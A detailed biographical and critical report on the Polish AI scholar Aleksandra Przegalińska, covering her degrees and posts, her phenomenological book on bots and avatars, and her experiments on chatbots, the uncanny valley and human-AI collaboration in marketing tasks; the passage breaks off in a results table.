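# Aleksandra Przegalińska: career, research and books

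## Education, appointments and honours

Aleksandra Przegalińska is a Polish philosopher and management scholar who studies how people deal with artificial intelligence, especially at work. She is a professor at Kozminski University, a private business school in Warsaw, and its vice-rector (deputy head) for innovation and AI. She wrote her philosophy doctorate on bots and avatars, moved on to experiments with chatbots, and has helped run the university since 2020. She also coordinates a European alliance of universities focused on AI and sits on a council that advises the Polish prime minister.

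### Studies and doctorate

Accounts of her first degrees differ. In a first-person author note on her Creativity Post page, she calls herself a graduate of philosophy and of journalism and communication studies at the University of Wrocław, with interdisciplinary humanities at a "Liberales Artes Academy". In a 2020 biography from the Instytut Polski, one of the Polish state's cultural institutes abroad, she has an MA in sociology from the University of Warsaw. The first-person note is more reliable, since she presumably wrote it. The sociology degree may be a confused reference to her time in New York, where sociology was her subject. Both accounts could be true, and only a university record would settle the question.

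Przegalińska went to the New School for Social Research in New York on a Fulbright scholarship, the US government's academic exchange grant. There she took part in research on identity in virtual reality, chiefly in Second Life, an online world where people move about as avatars. Kozminski University's *University authorities* page dates the Fulbright to 2007. The biography on Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Aleksandra Przegalińska* page gives 2012, and also lists a later period as visiting scholar at the New School and Brown University in 2014. The earlier date is safer because Kozminski is her employer and its page places the Fulbright in a dated series of grants: Foundation for Polish Science in 2010, Kosciuszko Foundation in 2014 and the "Mobility Plus" programme in 2016–2017. The Kosciuszko grant would also explain the 2014 visit. Later notes often shorten this to "graduated from The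 New School" without naming a degree, but she wrote only that she majored in sociology there as a Fulbright scholar.

In the second half of 2011, Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU law, and Poles chaired many of its working groups. According to the Aspen Institute Central Europe biography, Przegalińska chaired a "Media Regulation Working Party". Kozminski University gives the body's correct name, the Audiovisual Working Group, and states that she chaired it on behalf of the Ministry of Culture and National Heritage. That June, a committee of the Polish Senate (2011) was told that the group's tasks under the presidency would include preparing Council conclusions on digitising and protecting digital collections, which were relevant to the future of Europeana, the EU's online portal for cultural heritage. The evidence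 that she chaired the group comes from the two biographies, and she may well have supplied the text of both.

She received her doctorate in philosophy from the University of Warsaw's Institute of Philosophy in 2014, according to the page *Aleksandra Przegalińska* from ABSL, a Polish business-services association. Her thesis was on the phenomenology of virtual beings, meaning how people experience the bots and avatars they meet in digital environments. A Harvard profile, the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Aleksandra Przegalinska*, names the same institute and gives the field as the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Kozminski's page lists a "Doctor of Social Sciences", which looks like a confusion with the higher degree she took later.

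### Research posts in the United States

Przegalińska was already an assistant professor at Kozminski when she went to the Center for Collective Intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she and the researcher Peter Gloor studied how people respond to chatbots. Biographies variously describe her at MIT as a visiting scholar, research fellow or postdoctoral research fellow. Kozminski University's entry is the most precise, and lists her as a visiting scholar in 2016–2017 and again in 2019. The Polish "Mobility Plus" scholarship covers the same years as the first stay and probably paid for it. "Postdoctoral" is therefore a fair description of the work, though it does not imply a continuous salaried post at MIT from 2016 to 2019. Kozminski University's *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska receives the title of professor of social sciences* (2026) lists Columbia University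 alongside MIT as a former affiliation, without dates. American institutions' profiles of her do not mention Columbia, and it is the least well-supported item in the American part of her record.

Przegalińska's next appointment was at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a private research institute. The *Aleksandra Przegalinska* page of The Daily Economy, AIER's own publication, lists her as a Visiting Research Fellow from March to May 2021. Biographies from 2020 give that autumn as her start date and the automation of work as her research topic, while Kozminski's 2026 announcement gives her the higher title of "Senior Research Fellow". This report follows AIER's page on the title and dates because AIER is the better authority on its own appointments.

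Przegalińska's lasting affiliation has been with Harvard. Some biographical notes link her to the Labor and Worklife Program and others to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, but these are successive names for the same institution. Harvard Law School set up the programme in 2002 to study labour markets and labour law, and it became the Center in 2023, according to the Center's *About CLJE* page. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported the launch that January as a revamp and expansion of the programme, with more emphasis on strategies for worker advocacy.

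Her rank there has changed once. In 2021 The Daily Economy said she was due to start at Harvard that autumn as a Senior Research Fellow. Her actual title was Senior Research Associate, and an older staff list of the Center for Labor and a Just Economy gives her subject as "AI, Robots, and the Future of Work". Her current profile on the centre's site calls her a "CLJE Fellow", although the photo caption still gives the old title. The dates usually given are March 2022 for Senior Research Associate and April 2026 for CLJE Fellow. They are consistent with the centre's pages, which are undated.

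The centre's own wording is preferable to two other versions. The European Economic Congress speaker page *Aleksandra Przegalińska* (2020) already lists her as Senior Research Associate at Harvard, a year before AIER's publication described the post as still to come. Either the organisers updated the page later or it listed the post before she took it up. The Women in Tech Summit's *Aleksandra Przegalińska* page divides the affiliation into two roles, "visiting scholar at Harvard University" and research affiliate of the centre. None of these titles is a Harvard professorship, and she has kept her post in Warsaw throughout.

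### Habilitation and professorial title

Poland has a degree above the doctorate, the habilitation, that English-speaking systems lack. Scholars earn it with a body of independent research and then write "dr hab." before their names. A university may then employ them in the job of university professor. The title of professor is separate from that job. The President of Poland confers it for life, and its holders write "prof. dr hab."

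The career of Kozminski's rector, Grzegorz Mazurek, shows how Polish academic steps translate into English titles. According to Polish Science's *Professor Grzegorz Mazurek becomes the rector of the Kozminski University in Warsaw* (2020), he earned his doctorate in 2005, gained his habilitation and a university professorship in 2012, and received the title of professor from the President on 11 May 2020. Kozminski University's *Prof. Grzegorz Mazurek* page lists him in English as an associate professor before May 2020 and a full professor from then on.

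Przegalińska completed her habilitation in management at Kozminski, a business school, in 2020. The biography on Digital Cultures' *Aleksandra Przegalińska* page, which dates from before that autumn, already includes it. Her earlier degree, from Warsaw, was in philosophy.

Przegalińska received the title of professor by a presidential decision of 2 June 2026, published in the official gazette, Monitor Polski, on 16 July (*Postanowienie w sprawie nadania tytułu profesora*, 2026). The decision confers the title on 96 people. She is number 67, among the social scientists, and the only person on the list in the discipline of management and quality sciences. The decision gives her degree as "dr hab.", which confirms her habilitation and shows that she did not already hold the title. Kozminski had announced the news on 2 July.

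Recent biographies disagree about her title. "Associate professor", used in the Women in Tech Summit's note, was correct until 2 June 2026, when "prof. dr hab." became correct. Any earlier use of "prof. dr hab." was premature. Kozminski put "Prof." before her name for years, but this doesn't show which title she held, because Polish universities also use it as a courtesy for people in university professorships.

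### Posts at Kozminski University

Przegalińska became a vice-rector of Kozminski University when Mazurek took over as rector on 1 September 2020. The university's *On the last day of Prof. Witold Bielecki's term as Rector* (2020) reports that new vice-rectors "starting their mission" attended the ceremony the day before. Her first portfolio was international cooperation and "ESR", which probably stands for ethics and social responsibility. She succeeded Mazurek, who had been vice-rector for international relations from 2012 to 2020.

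It is less clear when her portfolio changed to innovation. Kozminski University (2024) announced in April of that year that Mazurek would serve a second term from 1 September. The change may have come then, since a new term is a natural time to reshuffle deputies, but this is a guess. It had happened by 21 November 2025, when Kozminski University's *Professor Aleksandra Przegalińska named AI Visionary of the Year* (2025) gave her title as "Vice-Rector for AI and Innovation". The title still varies between that, "Innovation and AI" and "Innovation", apparently for the same office. The university's own page of authorities uses the newer heading, "Vice-Rector for Innovation", but its biography still describes her AIER research as about to begin in the fall of 2020.

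She belongs to the Department of Management in Networked and Digital Societies and heads the Human-Machine Interaction Research Center, also called Human Race. The centre organises conferences, seminars and workshops, works with research centres in Poland and abroad, and maintains ties with technology companies.

The Center for Labor and a Just Economy describes Przegalińska as leader of the AI in Management programme, while the Digital Cultures biography describes her as one of its leaders. Kozminski University calls her co-author of a specialisation in management and artificial intelligence, taught in English to undergraduates. This is very likely the same programme, in which case she shares credit for it.

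### The EUonAIR alliance

The largest project she directs is EUonAIR, short for "European University on AI in Curricula, Smart UniverCity and (Return) Mobility". It is one of the alliances that the European Commission funds so that universities in different countries can share courses, students and administration. Some notes call Przegalińska "the leader" and omit Izabela Grabowska, also a professor at Kozminski, but the two coordinate the project jointly, as Kozminski University (2024) stated when the bid succeeded.

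Membership figures range from ten to more than thirty, depending on who counts as a member. The authoritative list is the European Commission's *European Universities 2024 Erasmus+ call* (2024), with ten full partners from eight countries:

- Poland: Kozminski University and the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology
- Germany: HTW Berlin and Heilbronn University of Applied Sciences
- France: ESSCA, a business school in Angers
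- Spain: Abat Oliba CEU University in Barcelona
- Lithuania: ISM University of Management and Economics
- Luxembourg: Luxembourg School of Business
- Greece: the University of Piraeus Research Center
- Croatia: Zagreb School of Economics and Management

Kozminski's 2024 announcement also listed five associates, including Lviv Polytechnic and the Swiss university SUPSI. ESSCA's later page, *European University Alliance EUonAIR*, lists more than twenty, including city governments and chambers of commerce. Some biographies give a total of 16 institutions, which matches neither the Commission's list nor the 2024 announcement.

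The grant of €14.4 million goes to the EUonAIR alliance as a whole and runs from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028. According to Agence Europe's *Fourteen new European university alliances have been selected under Erasmus+ programme* (2024), this was the maximum for each of the fourteen alliances chosen in June 2024.

The partners plan to use the money to build MyAI, a virtual campus with a shared course catalogue and shared computing, and to bring AI into university management and teaching across subjects. "Smart UniverCities" refers to joint projects with city governments on matters such as transport and energy. "Return mobility" covers the stage of an exchange that universities tend to neglect, when a student or lecturer comes home and has to use what they learned abroad. A EUonAIR fact sheet lists targets of openings for study abroad in at least 40% of curricula by 2030 and a self-sustaining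 joint university by 2040. These are the alliance's own promises, and its visible results so far are smaller in scale, such as the student hackathon that ESSCA hosted in Lyon in February 2026 and a symposium on behavioural AI that April.

### The Council for the Future

On 10 February 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk presented a new Council for the Future (Rada Przyszłości), with Przegalińska among its members, according to Gov.pl's *Future Council* (2026). *Członkowie Rady Przyszłości*, the membership list from the government's press office, Centrum Informacyjne Rządu, lists her as one of three appointees who missed the event. The council's legal basis is the prime minister's order of 31 March, published in Monitor Polski as *Zarządzenie w sprawie Rady Przyszłości* (2026), which creates the council and names its nineteen members, with the finance and economy minister, Andrzej Domański, as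 chair. On the council's status and powers, the order takes precedence over the February speeches.

Under the order, the council is an auxiliary body of the prime minister. It is to find ways to turn Poland into a highly developed economy with a strong technological base. Its members are to propose how universities and research institutes can produce more valuable intellectual property, how to turn research into products faster, and how to draw private capital into technology companies. They are also to look for obstacles to hiring scientific talent and releasing data safely, and for ways public procurement could create demand for innovations. They may suggest legislation but cannot enact or block anything. They reach their positions by agreement, meet at least once a quarter and are unpaid.

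Artificial intelligence does not appear in the order, so her seat covers innovation policy in general and gives her no regulatory power over AI. Kozminski University describes her as one of the few academics on the council, which matches the membership list. Most of the others run or invest in companies; the clearest exceptions are Dominik Batorski and Piotr Sankowski of the University of Warsaw and the virologist Krzysztof Pyrć, who heads the Foundation for Polish Science.

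### Honours and advisory work

The best documented of her honours is the "Internationalization Stars" award of January 2026. The conference of Polish university rectors and the Perspektywy Education Foundation give it for opening Polish higher education to other countries. Kozminski University's *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska awarded the “Internationalization Stars 2026” prize* (2026) gives her AI-based educational and research projects as the reason for the award. Universities nominated 56 candidates, and a jury chose nine. Her category is "Development Star" in that text and "Rising Star" in the university's July announcement, evidently two translations of one Polish name. She also received a lesser distinction, "AI Visionary of the Year", on 20 November 2025 at AI-Poland Conf, a one-day conference for developers in Warsaw.

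Biographical notes also list the Digital Shapers award in education, in 2018 and 2024, and the 2020 Hortensja award for popularising science. The notes don't name the awarding bodies or give their reasons, and Kozminski omitted both prizes from its July 2026 list of her recent distinctions. They are evidence of public visibility more than of scholarly standing. The university's page lists an earlier academic honour, the science minister's award for outstanding young scientists, but gives no year.

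Outside the university, Przegalińska has sat on the programme council of Startup Hub Poland since 2015. In December 2025 she joined the supervisory board of the European Cultural Foundation, an independent body in Amsterdam that has promoted a shared sense of Europe through culture since 1954 (Kozminski University, *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska appointed to the Supervisory Board*, 2025). She is also a scientific adviser to CampusAI, a Polish start-up in AI education, and this commercial tie is relevant when weighing her recommendations of AI training.

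## Philosophical work on virtual beings

Przegalińska wrote her doctoral thesis, *Fenomenologia istot wirtualnych* (The Phenomenology of Virtual Beings), under Zofia Rosińska of the University of Warsaw. The Kraków publisher Universitas published the resulting book, *Istoty wirtualne*, in 2016. Most of its text matches the thesis, according to Sylwia Psica's review *Świat pod lupą fenomenologa* (2017).

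The "virtual beings" in both titles are bots and avatars. A bot is a program that acts on its own, for example by holding a conversation. An avatar is a figure that a person controls, such as the body a user moves around in Second Life. Phenomenologists describe experience from the first-person point of view, so a phenomenologist studying a chatbot asks what the user takes it to be while talking to it, rather than how its code works.

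Przegalińska sees two currents in the phenomenology of technology. In the first, philosophers continue a twentieth-century tradition and criticise technology from outside. In the second, which she calls experimental phenomenology or neurophenomenology, they work with cognitive scientists and help to make technology. She places her own work in the second current and aims to analyse what happened when phenomenology collided with engineers' ways of building technology, and to apply an experimental method to bots and avatars.

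Przegalińska treats Martin Heidegger and, less predictably, the Polish philosopher Leopold Blaustein as pioneers of the field. In 1938, Blaustein published a study of how people perceive radio plays. Her supervisor, Rosińska, had written a book on Blaustein's account of media audiences, which may have influenced the choice.

### From cybernetics to the embodied mind

Przegalińska's history of AI starts with postwar cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. She then turns to the computational theory of mind, according to which thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as a computer runs a program. If that is right, the body matters little, and a suitable program could think on any machine.

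Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, spent decades arguing against this view. He argued that people cope with everyday situations through skills and a sense of what matters, which nobody can fully write out as facts and rules. A program that stores facts also needs rules for deciding which facts are relevant, then rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. A person making tea does not first run through a list of the irrelevant objects in the kitchen.

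Przegalińska then turns to the philosophers behind this criticism. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, distinguished the body as a physical object from the lived body, which its owner experiences as the point from which everything else is near or far. Merleau-Ponty made the lived body the basis of perception. In his best-known example, a blind man practised with a cane stops perceiving it as an object in his hand and feels things through it. Similarly, an experienced Second Life user can steer an avatar through a doorway without thinking about the keys.

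Psica notes with interest how Przegalińska links the development of phenomenology to changing views of the body's intentionality, meaning its directedness towards things in the world. Przegalińska believes this change helped to break the habit of treating mental functions as functions of the brain alone.

Przegalińska calls Merleau-Ponty's work the inspiration for the whole embodied approach to the mind, which grew quickly from the late 1990s. The approach includes theories that disagree with one another. Embodied functionalists still define mental states by what they do, but hold that the body and its surroundings help perform those functions. Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further with the "extended mind", arguing that a notebook constantly consulted by a man with memory loss can count as part of his memory.

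Enactivists hold that an organism's mind consists in keeping itself alive and making sense of its surroundings. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because of how the bacterium lives. This standard is hard for a chatbot to meet, because it has no body to maintain and nothing at stake.

Przegalińska takes her method from Francisco Varela, the biologist who founded neurophenomenology. Varela wanted to combine brain measurements with disciplined first-person descriptions, and listed four elements of the discipline: suspending ordinary assumptions, attending closely to the experience, describing what stays constant in it, and training until the skill is stable. Przegalińska admits that Varela never took an interest in robotics or AI, so the method needs adapting for use on technology.

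One example of such research, listed in her bibliography, is a 2010 experiment in which Dotov, Nie and Chemero briefly disrupted the link between the mouse and the screen while people played a simple video game. The players' hand movements changed measurably during the disruption, which the researchers took as evidence for Heidegger's claim that people pay little attention to a tool they are using until it malfunctions.

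### What a bot is and what an avatar is

In her own analyses, Przegalińska treats the first-person experience of entering a virtual world as an experiment and supports it with findings from neuroscience. A psychologist would not accept this as an experiment, because there is no control condition and the observer is also the theorist. This method can produce a careful description of an encounter, but it cannot show how common the experience is. She later tested reactions to an avatar in a laboratory.

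Przegalińska bases her account of bots on two chatbots: ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s and which imitated a psychotherapist, and A.L.I.C.E., a later and more elaborate program. She argues that users experience such a bot as a person with whom contact is possible. She takes her idea of empathy from Edith Stein, a student of Husserl's, for whom it meant grasping another person's experience as belonging to that person. In her view, a user who talks to a chatbot directs this kind of empathy at another's personality, rather than merely projecting human features onto an object. She concludes that designers should consider the effects of this empathy.

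An obvious difficulty is that Stein's empathy is directed at someone who has experiences, and ELIZA had none. A phenomenologist can answer that the description concerns only the user's side, just as a person frightened by a shadow is really frightened, whatever the shadow is. That answer works, but it makes the "personal character" that Przegalińska finds in bots a feature of how people meet them, which is not evidence about whether bots have experiences.

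Her essay on therapeutic bots, *Bot lekarzem duszy?* (2016), weakens the case against projection. ELIZA looked for patterns in a sentence, rearranged the words and returned them as a question, or replied with a stock phrase. She writes that most people who talked to it took the sessions seriously, even though Weizenbaum had told them it was only a program. But she attributes much of this to autosuggestion and says ELIZA succeeded mainly because its patients wanted to be deceived, which sounds closer to projection than to empathy in Stein's sense.

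The essay's historical claims also need checking. Przegalińska describes ELIZA as a tool used in treating psychiatric patients, some of whom felt better for being heard. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, her main source on ELIZA, presents the program and a sample conversation but reports no such treatment. Her account of PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built at Stanford in 1972 to simulate a paranoid patient, is better supported. Even observers with psychiatric training often couldn't tell from the dialogue alone that PARRY was a machine.

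Przegalińska's series ends with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that joined Twitter in March 2016 and was posting racist messages within a day. She calls Tay an amalgam of patients, a bot that reflected the people who wrote to it.

Avatars raise a different problem because users meet them as versions of themselves. *Istoty wirtualne* describes an avatar as a virtual representation of a person in a computer game, with humanlike abilities to sense and move. Przegalińska draws on the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued in 1987 that bodily experience supplies basic patterns of thought such as "inside" and "outside". A Second Life user can apply these patterns on the screen, by entering a house or keeping away from a stranger, while their physical body sits in a chair.

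She also cites neuroscience to argue that using avatars is connected to the brain's structural representation of the body. She leaves open whether this justifies talk of an extended, virtual "I". Her caution is sensible, because the connection shows that people can incorporate a figure on a screen into their actions, as they do a cane, but it would take a further argument to show that the self is extended too.

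The essay on bots approaches the same question through the work of the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who studied players of text-based online role-playing games. Turkle found that some came to treat "real life" as one more window on the screen. Przegalińska considers what this means for identity. Under an older ideal, a single coherent self was a sign of health, but these players kept several selves that did not fit together and felt no guilt about it. She suggests that this partly explains ELIZA's popularity, since people happily gave it false names and made up stories.

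### Did phenomenology change artificial intelligence?

The library catalogue gives the book's subtitle as *jak fenomenologia zmieniała sztuczną inteligencję* ("how phenomenology was changing artificial intelligence"), while Psica's review has *zmieniła* ("changed"). The catalogue is the better authority for a title, and its version makes a weaker claim because it describes a change in progress, not a completed one. Przegalińska makes an even weaker claim in the introduction, where she says she wanted to draw attention to phenomenology's role in examining and crossing the limits of technology.

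Psica objects that the book never clearly answers the question of how phenomenology changed AI. She proposes a more accurate subtitle, either "how phenomenology changed the perception of artificial intelligence" or one about how phenomenology might influence AI in future.

The claim fits some research well. Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT drew on Heidegger for a 1987 program that played a video game by responding to the situation on the screen, with little advance planning. Enactive cognitive science, which Przegalińska covers at length, openly draws on phenomenology.

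Robotics is a less clear case. Her bibliography includes "Intelligence without Representation", the 1991 paper in which Rodney Brooks described robots that reacted directly to their sensors and kept no central model of the world. This approach clearly resembles Merleau-Ponty's ideas, but Brooks wrote in the paper that his work was based on engineering considerations and not inspired by Heidegger. Engineers and philosophers had reached similar conclusions by different routes, which is a weaker connection than one group changing the other's thinking.

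The subtitle fits today's language models worst. Przegalińska presents embodied cognitive science as an alternative to both the computational theory of mind and connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units. Language models descend from connectionism and learn mainly from text, without a body, yet they converse, write and program well enough for daily professional use. Their success supports part of Dreyfus's criticism, since nobody built them by writing out common sense as rules, but it counts heavily against the stronger view that a machine needs a body to handle ordinary language.

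A defender of embodiment can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models indirectly inherit the results of bodily experience, or that fluent performance is not understanding. Both replies may be right, but neither restores the prediction that machines without bodies would fail at these tasks.

Przegalińska noticed the change of direction early, writing in the essay on bots that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, was displacing older kinds of AI. Around the start of 2021 she told Patryk Zakrzewski, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Shattering Our Framework*, that deep neural networks were the important breakthrough. These networks did not come out of phenomenology, and neither did her recent examples, the text generator GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play several board games.

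Psica considers the book's construction its most serious flaw, especially in the first part. She found the introduction chaotic and off-putting because it packs so many names, terms and statements of purpose into almost forty pages. Przegalińska also announces a "first thesis" there, and Psica could not find a second of equal weight. This objection is minor, because the two tasks that follow make the plan clear enough. The introduction's length is harder to justify, since it fills over a sixth of the main text.

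Psica also found too little about AI itself, though Przegalińska gives 48 pages to its history and problems. The chapters on what a bot is and what an avatar is total 31 pages, although the book is named after them. Psica felt that the book ended where the subject of its title began, and suggested a second volume. Przegalińska had said in advance that she was not offering a complete phenomenology of virtual beings, because the field was too new.

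Psica praises the middle of the book for its eloquent and learned account of phenomenology and cognitive science, especially on embodiment. She calls the book important for readers interested in the philosophy of mind and new technology, which seems fair. *Istoty wirtualne* is stronger as a guide to the embodied mind than as a history of AI. Its most durable idea is that people respond to a conversational program as they would to a person, even when they know it is a program.

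### Simulation and machine consciousness

Przegalińska ended the essay on bots by remarking that simulation is still enough for us in bots, which pretend to be people and to reason. In *To Better Grasp Human Nature*, a 2019 interview with Academia, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, she set a higher standard for AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, had counted a machine as intelligent if it did something that people would call intelligent in a human. She considered this a test of behaviour only. She said the aim now was to recreate some mental functions in artificial systems so that they could act, adapt and solve problems.

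In the interview, Przegalińska uses "simulation" in two senses. The bad sense is pretence by simple tricks, and her example is a bot that turns every statement into a question, as ELIZA did. The good sense is doing in a computer what would be hard to do physically, such as running a neural network or modelling how a population evolves. The two differ in how a system produces its behaviour, so a convincing conversation cannot show which kind of simulation it is.

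Her test for language is whether the system can map the meanings of words. Language models pass at least a modest version of this test because they represent words by their relations to other words and use those relations to produce new sentences, which goes far beyond ELIZA's reshuffling. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on whether meaning also requires contact with the things the words refer to. The embodied tradition of her book would set a stricter standard here than her test does.

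She thought a machine could recreate mental functions, and even be given a sense of empathy, without feeling anything. Her example was DeepMind's plan for a network with a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. She said such a system might register that a speaker was nervous or impatient without being aware of anything. This is consistent with her account of ELIZA, in which only the human feels empathy.

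Przegalińska called machine consciousness the "Holy Grail" of AI research because building it would help people understand their own minds. She was not sure she wanted it, and added, "Fortunately, I don't think that will be possible in the near future." Her reason was that consciousness is a vague concept and neuroscience has no explanation for it.

That is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a conscious machine, but a weaker reason to think none will appear, since engineers often build things before anyone can explain them. If they built a conscious machine this way, people might fail to recognise it.

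Expert opinion has also become more divided. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2025), Chalmers argued in 2023 that AI consciousness was about 25% likely within a decade. That year, a group including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found that many mainstream theories implied no obvious technological barrier to it, and in 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, another leading computer scientist, asserted that AI systems were already conscious. Rzeczpospolita's *Eksperci badają, czy AI może zacząć czuć* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic were all researching the question by July 2026. This does not prove Przegalińska wrong, but she gave her answer in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and it may not reflect what she thinks now.

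## Experiments on people working with chatbots

In her book on virtual beings, Przegalińska relied mainly on descriptions of her own encounters with bots and avatars. From about 2017 she ran experiments with other people, first measuring their bodily reactions to a chatbot and later having judges grade the work they did with one. Leon Ciechanowski co-authored nearly every study described below.

### A text chatbot and a talking avatar

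Przegalińska and Ciechanowski worked on the first experiment with Mikołaj Magnuski and MIT's Peter Gloor, and the four published it as *In the shades of the uncanny valley* (2019). Participants chatted with a chatbot. One group read its answers on a screen, while the other also saw an animated avatar read them aloud.

The title refers to a 1970 idea of the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who graphed people's affinity for an object against its human likeness. An industrial robot scores low on both. A toy robot with a face and limbs looks more human, and people like it better. Mori expected affinity to plunge just short of full human likeness, then recover for a real, healthy person. He called the plunge the uncanny valley. One of his examples was an artificial hand that passes for a real one until somebody shakes it and finds it cold. *Agent vs. Avatar* (Thaler, Schlögl and Groth, 2021)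 explains that Mori also thought movement would exaggerate the curve, so an animated face should be riskier than a still one.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that people apply their expectations of humans to anything that looks human enough. When the figure moves stiffly, it fails those expectations and may even remind people of someone sick or injured.

Ciechanowski's team recorded four bodily signals:

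- **Muscles.** Electromyography picks up electrical activity in muscles, including facial movements too small to see. The muscle that draws the eyebrows together tends to tense with displeasure, and the one that lifts the corners of the mouth tenses with a smile.
- **Heart.** An electrocardiogram gives the heart rate and the variation in time between beats. More variation usually goes with calm, and less with stress or vigilance.
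- **Breathing.** People often breathe faster when something excites or worries them, though talking changes breathing too.
- **Skin.** Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so conductance rises with arousal of any kind.

Of these, only the facial muscles show much about whether a feeling is pleasant. Skin conductance can rise because a participant finds an avatar creepy or interesting. The questionnaires are therefore important. They covered how humanlike the chatbot seemed, how much participants felt they were dealing with a real person, and whether they would want to cooperate with chatbots in future.

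People who used the text chatbot reported less uncanniness and negative feeling in questionnaires, and their bodily reactions were weaker. In the abstract, the researchers give the direction of these differences but not their size. Since the other participants also reported more uncanniness and negative feeling, their stronger bodily reactions more plausibly reflect unease than interest.

The cause is harder to identify because the avatar added several things at once. Participants saw a face, heard a synthetic voice and watched an animation whose lips and expressions may have matched the words badly. They also received each answer in both text and speech, which could itself be irritating. Separating these causes would require more groups, such as one with a voice but no face and another with a still face but no voice.

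The experiment also had only two conditions, which is too few to show an uncanny valley, because a curve that falls and then rises needs at least three points. A text chatbot also has no clear place on Mori's axis of human likeness, since it has no appearance but can write very much like a person. The experiment shows that people found one avatar more unpleasant than plain text. This result fits the uncanny valley, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the avatar was poor.

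Other researchers have sometimes concluded more from the experiment than it showed. Chaves and Gerosa (2019), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, cite it as evidence that making chatbots too human causes uncanny feelings. Their survey covers text chatbots and explicitly excludes studies of embodied ones, yet in this experiment the text chatbot was the one people were comfortable with.

### Later evidence on the uncanny valley

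Thaler and colleagues had more data points. They showed 215 people eight-second videos of six animated figures and found that the figures that looked more human also seemed eerier. The correlation was 0.57, so ratings of humanness accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of eeriness. This supports the 2019 result, with two reservations. Even the most humanlike figure averaged only 3.44 out of 7 for humanness, well short of where Mori's uncanny valley begins. The eeriness scale also included pairs such as "boring" and "shocking", so a figure could score as eerie partly because it was lively.

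Realism and movement are difficult to separate in this literature. Song and Shin (2022), in *Uncanny Valley Effects on Chatbot Trust, Purchase Intention*, compared a hyperrealistic animated shopping chatbot with a cartoonish still one, so the two differed in both realism and movement. They found that the link between humanlike design and eeriness depended on how familiar the avatar was.

The Leiden student van Driel (2024), in *More Human, Less Bot*, came closer to isolating the effect of the face. Participants watched recordings of the same customer-support conversation with no avatar, a still avatar or an avatar with facial expressions, and the three versions did not differ significantly in how humanlike they seemed. The participants only watched the conversation, and one student thesis cannot refute a laboratory study. Still, if adding a moving face has so little effect, the voice becomes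 a more likely explanation for the 2019 experiment's results. According to the 2025 review *From robots to chatbots*, studies comparing spoken with written chatbots are lacking because researchers have mostly tested voices inside avatars.

Bodily measurements can also differ from what people report. Zhang, Wang and Peng (2026), in *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, had 42 students talk to a virtual doctor that appeared as a woman, a cat or a ball with eyes and hands. All three used GPT-4. The students reported no significant differences in mood, but their heartbeat patterns were calmest with the cat and most stressed with the ball. This result doesn't fit a simple rule that more human-like figures cause more unease. The experiment had no text-only version, so it doesn't show whether the students would have been calmer without a figure.

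In *The Uncanny Valley*, an MIT thesis, Kishnani (2025) argues that almost-human writing can also cause unease. But in *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?* (2019), an experiment with 28 people, not knowing whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot did not harm users' experience. Dawid Ratajczyk writes in his Polish doctoral dissertation that researchers still dispute the causes of the uncanny valley effect, the shape of the curve and the conditions that alter it. The 2019 avatar experiment is a sound reason to test an avatar before adding it, but it does not justify avoiding avatars in general, especially now that animation and synthetic speech are so much better.

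### Managers and virtual assistants

After studying how chatbots make people feel, Przegalińska studied whether they help people work. Her main partner was Konrad Sowa, who later joined the marketing experiment. Their conference paper *Digital coworker* (2020) is about virtual assistants for managers. *Cobots in knowledge work* (2021), which they wrote with Ciechanowski for the Journal of Business Research, takes the word "cobot" from factories, where it means a robot that works beside a person.

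In the second paper they expected collaboration with AI to make managers more productive, and distinguished several degrees of how closely a worker and a system can work together. They concluded that AI in office work should develop towards close collaboration instead of full automation. That is partly a claim about whether people and AI achieve more together than AI does alone, so testing it requires a person working alone, an AI system working alone, and the two working together. The marketing experiment covered people working alone and with AI, but not AI working alone.

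### The marketing experiment

*Collaborative AI in the workplace*, which reports this experiment, appeared in the International Journal of Information Management in 2025. Przegalińska wrote it with Tamilla Triantoro, also her co-author on a book, and with Anna Kovbasiuk, Ciechanowski, Sowa and Richard Freeman, a Harvard labour economist.

An anonymous draft from October 2023, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration*, is almost certainly an earlier version of the published paper. Its title combines the same two management theories, its reference list includes work by four of the six authors, and its participants came from a large business school in Poland. The figures below come from the draft, which the team had prepared for a different journal, so the published figures may differ.

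The 94 participants were students and professionals, many of them senior managers on executive courses. They played marketers whose client was launching a chewing gum meant to give energy and relieve stress. The researchers randomly assigned 43 people to work with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 51 to work alone. They had programmed the assistant to give short answers and ask questions back, so that using it would be more like a conversation than a search. Participants had 45 minutes and took about 20 on average.

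Three marketing experts, two professors and a practitioner, graded the results from 1 to 5. The team had chosen the tasks to cover both simple and complex examples of routine and creative work.

| Task | Type | With assistant | Alone | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer persona | Routine, simple | 3.10 | 2.09 | 1.13 |
| Competitor analysis | Routine, complex | 3.33 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
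| Advertisement | Creative, simple | 3.17 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Product name | Creative, complex | 3.51 | 2.80 | 1.07 |
| All four | | 3.27 | 2.25 | 1.53 |

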